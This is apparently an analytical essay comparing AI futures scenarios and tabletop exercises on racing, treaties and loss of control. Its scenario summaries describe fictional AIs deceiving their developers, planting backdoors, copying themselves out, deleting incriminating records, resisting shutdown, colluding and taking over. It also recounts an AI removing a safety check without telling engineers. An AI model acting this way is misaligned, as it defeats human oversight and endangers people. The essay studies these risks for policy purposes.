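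RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, which vary by how many actors develop AGI and who gains from it. It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The team drafted the futures from existing research, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

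| Outcome | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| America gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: America and its allies pull ahead | The New '90s: America controls the best AGI |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2: China draws level | Authoritarian Advantage: China pulls ahead |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: AGI spreads to almost everyone | The AGI Coup: AGI weakens America and its adversaries alike |
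| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a leaky treaty | Mushroom Cloud Computing: war stops development |

Only the Canadian set makes control of the AI one of its main variables. Alignment is one of CFG's nine questions, but not one of the two it shows readers. RAND's table shows at a glance who won the race, but not whether the winner controlled its AI.

### How people lose control

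In Rogue ASI, some companies carefully contain their systems or build AI that never combines superintelligence, general intelligence and autonomy. More reckless developers overtake them by neglecting control, and at least one creates an AI that nobody can stop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't say which country it comes from. They treat one rogue AI and several as the same future, because a fight between rogue AIs would be unlikely to return control to people.

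People get little warning. The AI pretends to share their goals, develops medicines and perhaps weapons for its human allies, and may convince them that competing AIs are dangerous and must be shut down. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people and gets rid of them.

Rivalry is only part of the cause. Even the best control methods fail in this future, so a developer without competitors could also have lost control if it had built the same AI, though it would have had time to wait for better methods. Because of competition, the careful companies' restraint did not protect anyone.

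Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to be able to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it. This would probably require a binding agreement between at least the leading AI powers. They also recommend emergency plans to isolate or destroy a data centre and, if the AI escapes, to shut down the internet. They consider prevention far safer, since a new rogue AI might talk people out of acting while it grew stronger. Workshop participants discussed using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics worldwide, an option RAND's players had also discussed for dealing with the rogue agents, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

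In CFG's Loss of control ending, people have years of warning. FrontierAI, an American company, and UnboundAI, a Chinese one, automate their own research. Their governments support them and won't accept any delay that might give the other side a six-month advantage. By late 2027, a small team at FrontierAI distrusts the company's models because they behave too well. The company's lie detectors use older models as their standard of honesty, but those models may also have learned to deceive. Executives dismiss the team's concerns, and some who raise questions are demoted or get poor reviews. EthosAI, a more cautious American company, asks the government to slow development, but the government ignores it.

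Both leading companies then release superintelligent AIs, and others catch up. By 2030, AIs run entire organisations and people mostly approve their recommendations. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours, and the new leaders all want to build robots faster. Most of the advanced AIs turn out to have been misaligned, each in its own way. They have negotiated in secret and agreed to build a joint successor, like the AIs in AI 2027. Some of them still care about people, so the successor lets humanity live in comfortable safe zones that nobody may leave.

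Nobody investigates the warnings properly because of the race, but the race doesn't determine which ending people get. Take-off's other ending has the same race, warnings and decisions up to 2030, yet the AIs turn out to be broadly on humanity's side. Nothing a government or company does causes the difference, so by 2030 people are relying on luck, and any useful decision has to come earlier. Even in the happier ending, it isn't clear that people could correct the AIs, which sometimes put solving mathematical problems ahead of human interests.

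A much smaller failure has more effect on governments in CFG's Diplomacy scenario. Nova, FrontierAI's new assistant, secretly leaves backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers secure them. After its release, a user pushes one copy to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, and the copy uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers. The copies steal about $140,000 before FrontierAI, US Cyber Command and cloud companies shut them down. Stix and colleagues would probably class this as deviation, since the damage is small and people contain it. But it is public and easy to understand, and governments respond with a summit, money for alignment research and a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents.

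Despite the alarm, the agreement that follows only slows the race. The American president's advisers disagree about whether AI or China is the greater threat, much as the players in Two Moonshots did. Neither president will halt research at home, so they restrict only the public release of more capable models. In RAND's Corked Bottle, a serious accident leads to a treaty limiting AGI development itself. This too slows the race without ending it, because America and China both evade the treaty for the large advantage AGI could give them. Inspections are patchy, so each also suspects the other of cheating.

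In RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, AGI is cheap, and governments, companies and criminals all have it. Some of them build superintelligence with few safeguards, while others give AI tasks so complicated that nobody can check what it is doing. Systems malfunction and damage infrastructure, and states struggle to deal with so many crises at once. There is no leader whose caution could prevent these failures. Competition encourages developers to cut corners, but the technology's easy spread matters at least as much. Pavel and colleagues set out the assumptions behind each of their futures so that policymakers can judge for themselves, and they deliberately make no specific policy recommendations.

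### Victories that depend on control

The New '90s has the clearest national victory in the three sets. The American government takes direct control of AI development because AI helps attackers more than defenders. Foreign competitors are more than a year behind, and Washington decides who shares in the benefits. Pavel and colleagues say this outcome depends partly on success in alignment, but don't explain how anyone achieved it. A lead of over a year could have given American researchers time to work on alignment, but Pavel and colleagues use the lead only to explain American power.

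The scenario Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads more explicitly calls it a significant assumption that developers can make AGI reliable, and adds that researchers still disagree about whether this is possible and how to do it. Cold War 2 warns that rivalry leaves America and China little room to cooperate on safety and makes catastrophic failures more likely, but no such failure happens in the scenario.

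CFG gives a fuller explanation in Licensed utopia. In 2029, researchers find a way to detect whether an AI is being deceptive, then use older, aligned models to check newer ones and suggest corrections. In Unstable pause, by contrast, the AIs stop reasoning in readable text. The agreement to keep the most advanced models from the public is meant to reduce one danger, but it makes alignment harder because it also stops most outside researchers from studying them.

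CFG's Arms race scenario stops before either country has superintelligence, so it doesn't show whether either could control one. The danger is war, with automated command systems that launch retaliatory strikes within seconds. Misalignment is missing partly because of CFG's method. The researchers asked whether a different answer on alignment would change the decisions policymakers faced in this scenario, and moved variations that didn't matter enough into other scenarios. But anyone who reads only Arms race might conclude that war is the main danger of racing, though a race also leads to the Loss of control scenario.

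Cass-Beggs and da Mota are the most open about what a controllable superintelligence requires. In Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, people use trustworthy intermediate AIs to supervise more capable ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this is highly unlikely to work, especially in so short a time, but include it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They also want to show that success would bring other dangers, such as a war between two owners or permanent rule by one.

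The workshop participants who discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control saw no benefits in it. Some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and some said it would mean the end of the world. They were less worried about an American one because the United States was Canada's ally. Those who considered an American one thought the main risk was nuclear war, since a rival might attack before America's advantage became too great.

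If American leaders saw a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, they would have no reason to pause alone. In the invented example in the opening section, a unilateral pause was worth 38 to the side in the lead if its rival then became careful, because the rival's victory was worth 40. If that victory is worth nothing, the pause is worth nothing too, and racing is better unless misalignment is certain. A joint slowdown would still be worth 76.

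### Futures without probabilities

None of the three sets gives its futures numerical probabilities. CFG considered including them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their impact, including some they thought unlikely, and say that these futures are not predictions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years, a figure they use only as an illustration, would oblige governments to prepare.

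A government doesn't need to know the chance of a rogue superintelligence to see the value of measures that help in almost any future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call these "no regrets" policies, and include stronger cyberdefences, protection for whistleblowers and shared emergency procedures. They call measures aimed at one particular future "necessary bets", and want governments to start on both kinds now because there might not be time later.

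A government needs some idea of the odds when a measure that helps in one future does harm in another. For the Hyperpower scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest favouring whichever developer is most likely to resist takeover by a small faction. For the Rogue ASI scenario, they want governments to be able to stop every developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backing a trustworthy developer is 40 points better than stopping everyone if people can control superintelligence, and 60 points worse if they can't. Backing the developer is then better only if the chance that people can control it is above 60%.

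Cass-Beggs and da Mota think control is highly unlikely, so they would not back the developer. A reader who gave the three superintelligence futures equal weight would, because people keep control in two of them. The body of the report warns that control is highly unlikely, but the executive summary lists both controllable futures without that warning.

The share of futures in which people lose control also depends on how the writers divided up the possibilities. Rogue ASI is one of five futures, or 20%. If Cass-Beggs and da Mota had combined the two controllable superintelligence futures and split Rogue ASI into one future with a single rogue AI and another with several, the share would have been two of five, or 40%, with no change in the real risk. RAND's table gives every outcome two places, so its proportions don't indicate likelihood either.

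A fixed list can also go out of date. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace makes the scenarios AI Stall and Plateau look less likely, but each still takes up as much of its list as before. Cass-Beggs and da Mota already considered a stall unlikely and included it mainly to mark the lower limit of what might happen.

All three sets include loss of control, but they are not three independent warnings, because some of the same people were involved in more than one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advised CFG on its scenarios, along with Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027. Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report, also advised CFG.

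## Two later scenarios: rival AI companies, and a treaty to delay superintelligence

AI 2027 follows one AI company in each country, and its slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 letting people switch it off. Critics objected to both features, and the AI Futures Project has since published a scenario without them. It has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks the United States and China should do instead of racing.

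### Three American companies, a month apart

A writer named Steven produced the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) during MATS, a research training programme, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, each a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AIs more persuasive.

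| AI | Owner | Its goals | Whom it works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain | Misaligned | Deep-2 |
| Deep-1, later Deep-2 | DeepCent, in China | Misaligned | Agent-4 |
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs | Mostly aligned | The American government |
| Neuro-3 | NeuroMorph | Uncertain | Nobody, after NeuroMorph joins Elaris |

The three American companies need money to keep up with each other, so they start selling powerful models early. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses medicine. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Its logs show that it had identified the danger and didn't tell the engineers. Congress orders the companies to hand over their best models for security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the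 share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%. Elaris borrows NeuroMorph's methods and trains Elara-3 without the bad behaviour it had seen in earlier experiments.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect Agent-4, which prepares to leave. It uses its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal it, because copying itself onto the internet would leave it with few computers and no allies. DeepCent gives the stolen copy to Deep-1 to study, but Deep-1 is misaligned too and already runs most of DeepCent's research. The two AIs have no reason to trust each other, so they combine their work until neither can do without the other.

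The researchers' memo leaks in October, and NeuroMorph and Elaris merge. The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against its owners. But Agent-4 has already deleted the most damaging records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The human experts can't follow the argument well enough to be certain, but they conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President shuts it down.

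This puts the United States behind China for the first time, because DeepCent has learned so much from its stolen copy. The President uses the Defense Production Act to have most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris, which devotes 20% of its total computing power to alignment and control. DeepCent also stops running Agent-4 as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already copied itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers.

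### Agent-4 finds new hosts

In November, Agent-4 posts its weights across the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for it. Washington also gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris.

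More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India. They start by giving Agent-4 minor tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals, then helps governments fight the crime. As tensions rise, many of its hosts let it aim their drones and missiles. It also works with terrorists to make viruses. Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon.

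In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to ignore the warnings. Elara-3 advises against this because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the hostility and don't fear retaliation the way people do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

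Without a world war to exploit, the two misaligned AIs offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone if Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for America and its allies. As in AI 2027's slowdown ending, the AIs will design Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain, using a public arms control treaty as cover. Only the American AI tells its government about both the bargain and the treaty.

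For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power because the chips that will run Consensus-1 don't exist yet. The treaty holds, and in later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes. A world government led by the United States comes to run Earth, but people never get the other three quarters of space.

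### What near equals change

In this scenario, the President can shut down Agent-4 and keep using Elara-3, a second capable AI that also helps to expose Agent-4. OpenBrain's committee had only a much weaker model to fall back on. Other countries have no comparable substitute for Agent-4, so if America shuts it down, it has reason to look for hosts among them, and many are willing.

Having more developers also makes it more likely both that at least one aligns its AI and that at least one fails. Suppose each company has an independent 30% chance of aligning its AI (an invented figure). With one company, the chance of an aligned AI is 30% and the chance of a misaligned one is 70%. With three, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI is 97%. The outcome then depends on whether people can tell aligned AIs from misaligned ones, and on which kind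 is stronger.

Steven thinks aligned and misaligned AIs each have advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and get more computers from people who believe it, while a misaligned one can spread lies, break laws and threaten mass death without anybody's permission. He thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had improved more slowly.

He puts little weight on the extra pressure to hurry, because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027. In his story, competition does more good than harm, mainly because early sales lead to the hospital deaths, which alert the public to the danger. One reader doubted this and thought four deaths would stay in the news for only a day.

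The happier ending also depends heavily on Elara-3 being aligned, and Steven admits he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the three AIs could have made much the same bargain with nobody representing humans.

Even with Elara-3 on their side, people settle for a quarter of space, although the other side expects to lose a war nine times out of ten. Someone who cared only about the amount of space would accept a guaranteed quarter only if the chance of winning all of it was below 25%. Steven explains that Elara-3 is cautious and aims to avoid the deaths a war would cause. People alive in 2027 might well agree, since they keep all of Earth and give up only places nobody has visited.

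Kokotajlo finds the sequence of a crisis followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He also concedes a flaw in AI 2027, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending. Steven considers it just as plausible that the treaty would collapse into a world war. He chose the version in which the treaty holds, largely because that version was easier to work out.

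### The deal in AI 2040

In Steven's scenario, governments sign a treaty when misaligned AIs already control weapons, whereas in *AI 2040* they sign one before anyone has built such an AI. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the treaty delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that helps them.

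In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the President that nobody can control AI while the race continues. The President's advisers say China would carry on if America slowed down alone, so the President proposes that both countries slow down. China's leaders have similar fears and are losing the race, so an enforced tie appeals to them.

The two governments first order the few companies that can design or make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors then use sales records to trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. The team expects them to find 98.5%. These chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview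 with Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars.

Companies also have to publish how they design, train and align their most advanced models, though the weights and customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then notice a dangerous method, or a model that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. Publication makes inventing better algorithms less profitable, because competitors can copy them at once. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because it would rather AI improved through extra chips, which inspectors can count.

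Each country regulates its own companies, but both apply the same limit on AI capability, which they raise together. AI improves quickly in the early 2030s, and companies in other countries catch up. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses once AI is about as good as the best human experts. This is a slowdown by the AI Futures Project's standards, but only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live very comfortably on a dividend from AI profits.

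The pause is at this level because the AIs may still be misaligned, and people rely on containment, which they think could work for an expert-level AI but not for a superintelligence. The data centres' connections are so slow that smuggling out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people, who can still read the AIs' reasoning. Other teams constantly attack the defences to find weaknesses. If an AI starts to escape, people are ready to bargain with it.

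Meanwhile, billions of these AIs work on alignment. Their first task is to produce AIs that people can trust to do the research honestly. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain's team solves alignment in about three months. Kokotajlo now says a few months would probably not be enough, and that people working without AI would probably need more than a decade. When one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI could fix the failure afterward. Developers can't rely on doing that every time, because a misaligned AI may hide its faults.

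If the researchers haven't succeeded by 2040, the pause can continue. In the story they succeed by then, and governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while people keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs then build superintelligence. Alexander says this step comes so soon for the sake of the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

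### If the deal collapses

The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. That would be about 6% a year if the risk were constant.

If the treaty collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Kokotajlo expects the world to have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power by then, so a new race would go much faster than the one the treaty had stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Speeding up a race that was almost certain to end in extinction adds little risk, but the additional chips could turn a race that would have been slow and fairly safe into a disaster.

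The proposed answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so each side can destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. America's chips also need regular coded messages from China to keep running. A country that breaks the deal should therefore lose the computers it has gained since signing.

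An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the deal has a 48% chance of collapsing and carries a 5% risk of AI catastrophe if it holds. An optimist puts the risk at 10% from racing now and 50% from racing later with all the extra chips. A pessimist puts these risks at 60% and 70%.

| | Race now | Sign, and keep the extra chips after a collapse | Sign, and destroy them after a collapse |
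|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's overall risk | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| Pessimist's overall risk | 60% | 36% | 31% |

The pessimist should sign either way, but the optimist should sign only if the destruction works.

The idea resembles an earlier proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. In AI 2040, the two governments make that sabotage easy in advance. Friedman thinks this could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a surprise attack, so their owner can wait, but an exposed data centre gives each side a reason to strike first, perhaps on a false alarm.

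### The other branches

AI 2040 also sketches what happens if there is no deal. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, lists the other choices as racing, sabotage, slowing down and shutting down.

The race, called Plan D, produces superintelligence in 2031. Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race, because it would advance too fast for them to understand. If they kept control, a few of them could end up with permanent power. Sabotaging China might lengthen America's lead, but it would reduce the danger of misalignment only if American companies spent the extra time on alignment. It could also start a war.

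Plan C gives developers much less time than Plan A. They can't spend years studying roughly human-level AIs before having to trust them with alignment research, so they are more likely to trust a misaligned one.

Plan S, a shutdown, removes the danger of a misaligned superintelligence for as long as everyone complies. If the agreement breaks down, the danger returns, and it could be worse if companies have kept making better chips. The team left the ending of this branch open.

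In another branch, China signs the treaty but secretly continues developing AI. Its hidden project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2029, the world had the equivalent of about 200 million, and roughly half were being used for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power of the effort it has to overtake, and one reader calculated that it would not reach superintelligence until about 2044. Secrecy also keeps out foreign experts who might notice that the AI was misaligned, so China could lose control of it even if the project was never discovered.

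### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

The AI Futures Project considers its Plan A unlikely to happen. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, while Friedman reports estimates of 3–15% from individual authors. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the chance of getting one and avoiding catastrophe is about 8.5%.

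Friedman argues that countries facing a shared danger still have to settle who gains from an agreement. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. In the tabletop game where only China worried about misalignment, China could offer America nothing it wanted more than victory.

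Kokotajlo replies that American leaders should want to slow down for their own sake. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident in their owner's hands, whereas an AI built in a race would probably turn on its makers. He adds that a president could use a superintelligence, but not nuclear weapons, to win a domestic power struggle. These are strong reasons for a government that agrees with him about the risk, but they do little to persuade one that doesn't.

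China's leaders may also have interests that differ from their country's. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening Xi Jinping and his circle. Another replied that if the leaders refused the deal, they would lose the race and could then lose their power or their lives. Friedman thinks the leaders might understand this and still prefer a weaker AI that nobody else can inspect.

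He also doubts that an American president could take charge of privately owned data centres so quickly, because Congress, the courts and the states would all have a say. Another reader expected the government to go further and seize the companies, reasoning that no official who thought AI was this dangerous would leave it in private hands. Seizing them might make it easier for Washington to keep its side of the deal, but it would further concentrate control of AI, which Plan A is meant to prevent.

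Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks America should start by regulating its own companies, then invite China to match it. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. America wouldn't have to wait for a grand bargain, but this is the unilateral step that the President's advisers warn against in AI 2040. Friedman would also start with something smaller, such as limited inspections and tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and he regards Plan A as a distant possibility at best.

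### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Inspectors would need equipment that doesn't exist yet. Friedman notes that the team's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or behind schedule, although the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He adds that inspectors can detect violations but can't give a country a reason to comply.

The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of winning below 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader replied that China might join the treaty just to slow America down, and would regard a small hidden project as a bonus. That is a reason to doubt China's sincerity, but it doesn't raise the chance that a covert project with 500,000 chips would win.

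A better algorithm could undermine the plan more than hidden chips could, since it might let someone build a superintelligence on ordinary hardware. One critic wanted to ban researchers from sharing such discoveries. The team answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Also, if only the two governments knew of the algorithm, each could secretly run it.

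Romeo Dean, a co-author, has acknowledged that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators rather than from publication alone. Another critic imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI seem slightly smarter. Complaints reach an American agency whose 200 staff are also dealing with biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone finds signs that the method encourages scheming, European and American companies have copied it, and the President has to persuade other world leaders to abandon it. The critic guessed that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by no more than half.

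*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about training but says it has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments could have perfect information about every data centre and still disagree about whether an AI was safe enough to justify raising the limit.

Containment may fail too. One reader doubted that people would still have a choice about handing over power after years among millions of human-level AIs. The team replied that the pause should come earlier if containment didn't work at that level. That would require someone to notice the failure in time.

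### Stopping completely

If two governments are willing to do all this, they might be able to stop racing altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would block superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

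The critic who imagined the Indian paper would go further and destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. This would deal with accumulated chips without anyone having to bomb a data centre in Mongolia. Governments can also police factories more easily than ideas, because factories are physical. If the agreement failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AIs again, and could use that time to negotiate another agreement.

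The AI Futures Project accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry is again a covert project. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when everyone else has millions, but it could be decisive once the world has got rid of them. The critic thought spies would probably discover the project, and that most of its chips would wear out in about five years. A secret AI would also have few robots and computers to take over.

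Alexander and the critic also disagree about whether a long delay would make the world safer. Alexander worries that it would leave the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that advanced AI might have prevented. The critic expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic over a century, and so better able to build AI safely. Plan A requires the deal to last only about a decade, but it also requires keeping billions of possibly misaligned AIs contained during that time.

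## How the cases compare, and what such exercises can show

In almost all of these exercises and scenarios, organisers, writers or dice rolls determine whether the AI is misaligned. The exception is Two Moonshots, where RAND left the question to the players' judgement.

| Case | Source of the misalignment | Who knows of it | Can the leader still stop? | How it ends | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
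| Intelligence Rising | A safety check at deployment, usually by dice | Everyone knows the risk, nobody the result | Yes, until deployment | Varies | 43 |
| AI 2027 | The writers | Agent-4; its developers only suspect | Yes, until about the end of 2027 | Extinction, or rule by a small committee | One story, two endings |
| AI Futures Project exercise | Dice at the start | The AI player, and in some games nobody else | Depends on the players | Usually with superintelligence | More than 30 |
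| Two Moonshots | Players' own beliefs | Nobody | Probably, but players only give advice | Advice to the president | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | An inject halfway through (agents out of control, goals unknown) | Every player, after a simulated week | No | Advice to the president | 4 |
| Rogue ASI | The writers | Almost nobody until it is too late | Only before building it | The AI gets rid of people | One story |
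| CFG's Take-off | The writers, in one of two endings | A small team suspects | Until about 2030 | Life in safe zones, or prosperity run by AI | One story, two endings |
| Rival American companies | The writers | Researchers suspect, then a rival AI does | America can, but other countries keep Agent-4 running | People keep Earth and a quarter of space | One story |
| AI 2040, Plan A | The writers treat it as an open risk | Both governments fear it | Yes, under a treaty | Aligned superintelligence in 2040 | One main path, several branches |

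An exercise that leaves alignment out of its script can show only the worries that players bring with them. Some players in Two Moonshots stressed safety, but RAND had picked them for their careers and expertise. Trade officials given the same briefing might never have mentioned safety, and that wouldn't have meant the AI was safe.

Exercises that script misalignment in advance have a different drawback, because they can't show how likely it is. Players in Robot Insurgency would meet rogue agents in every run, whether the real chance of such an attack was 1% or 90%.

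A scripted failure is still useful for studying how people respond. The AI Futures Project's exercise can also test whether they recognise misalignment, because the dice sometimes make the AI aligned.

### What leaders do when the evidence is unclear

Leaders with ambiguous evidence of misalignment usually carry on, but most of them are fictional. Real people made the choice in Intelligence Rising, where no team that was ready to deploy waited because of safety concerns. Among the fictional leaders, AI 2027's committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, and executives in CFG's Take-off dismiss their staff's doubts. In the scenario with rival companies, the President shuts Agent-4 down once experts think it is more likely than not misaligned.

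The fictional decisions show what well-informed writers find believable, and those writers didn't work independently. Kokotajlo led the work on AI 2027, helped with the scenario about rival companies and advised CFG. Players can also be too suspicious. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, they mistook an aligned AI for a misaligned one because it admitted to holding back its abilities.

A long lead gives the leader time to pause but doesn't make it willing to. OpenBrain gets through its pause because America has computing power in reserve and the alignment research succeeds quickly. If the research takes longer, as Kokotajlo now expects, a two-month lead is far too short, and even a year might not be enough.

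A deal with the rival makes a lead less important, but the side that is ahead has to want the deal. In the AI Futures Project's two variants, a worried American government got its pause and a worried Chinese government didn't, though each variant was run only once. Teams in Intelligence Rising signed treaties but usually cheated on them. A lasting deal therefore seems to need inspections that neither side can easily evade and a leading side that fears its own AI.

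Proof of misalignment tends to arrive after the leader in the race has begun to slow down. In AI 2027, the researchers get it only after the committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. In Take-off, it never arrives. A leader who refuses to give anything up without proof may never get any, so it helps to have a step that sacrifices little and could produce some. Locking the memory set OpenBrain back much less than switching Agent-4 off did, and it led to the evidence that justified the shutdown.

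### Finding problems and estimating chances

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, then chairman of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, wrote that games can produce knowledge useful for planning, but also "valid-looking garbage". He thought users could learn to tell the two apart, but that gaming needed to become a profession before its results would reliably merit the confidence people already had in them.

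Political scientists increasingly use games as a research method. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend games for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe. They also stress ecological validity, or how closely a study's conditions resemble real life. This can differ greatly between parts of the same exercise, since former deputy secretaries arguing in a mock Principals Committee are doing something close to their old jobs, while nobody has experience of bargaining with a superintelligence.

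One game can be enough to find a neglected problem. A single group in Robot Insurgency pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, on which almost every plan relied. Anyone can check that reasoning without trusting the game. Smith and colleagues defend their exercises on these grounds, saying that games help people explore a policy problem when they don't yet know which factors matter. They put off judging which policies are best until they have run each scenario many more times.

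Estimating a probability is much harder. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes "analytic wargames", in which designers control the variables, run the game many times and test a specific hypothesis, as in a scientific experiment. Most of the self-described analytic games it reviewed fell short of this standard because they had too few baseline runs for comparison or made too little allowance for bias. League and Dawson mainly blame limited resources. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, give a cultural reason: the guild-like communities around wargames have often resisted advances in social science.

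A simple calculation shows how little a few runs can rule out. It assumes that the runs are independent and that a given outcome is equally likely in each, which favours the organisers.

| Runs in which an outcome never appeared | Chance per run that would still produce no cases about one time in 20 |
|---|---|
| 4, as in Robot Insurgency | 53% |
| 6, as in Two Moonshots | 39% |
| 43, as in Intelligence Rising | 7% |

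An outcome that never occurred in Robot Insurgency could therefore still be more likely than not in any given run. The finding that no team delayed deployment in 43 games looks much firmer, provided most of the games reached a deployment decision, but it applies only to that game and to similar players.

Running more games with the same guest list would give more precise results for that group, but it wouldn't correct for who gets invited. RAND invited some people because other invitees or its own AI experts recommended them. Someone who thinks AGI is hype is less likely to be invited this way, or to accept.

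When players in the AI Futures Project's exercise run out of time for a treaty, this is partly because of the pace the organisers set before the game. The project could run the same game with nine months until superhuman AI and with three years. If treaties failed equally often in both versions, the main obstacle would probably be distrust, but if they succeeded in the longer one, it would probably be lack of time.

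League and Dawson also warn that games give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. A real president can put off a decision for weeks, but people who have given up an afternoon to play expect something to happen. This could make both reckless deployments and dramatic shutdowns seem more common than they would be.

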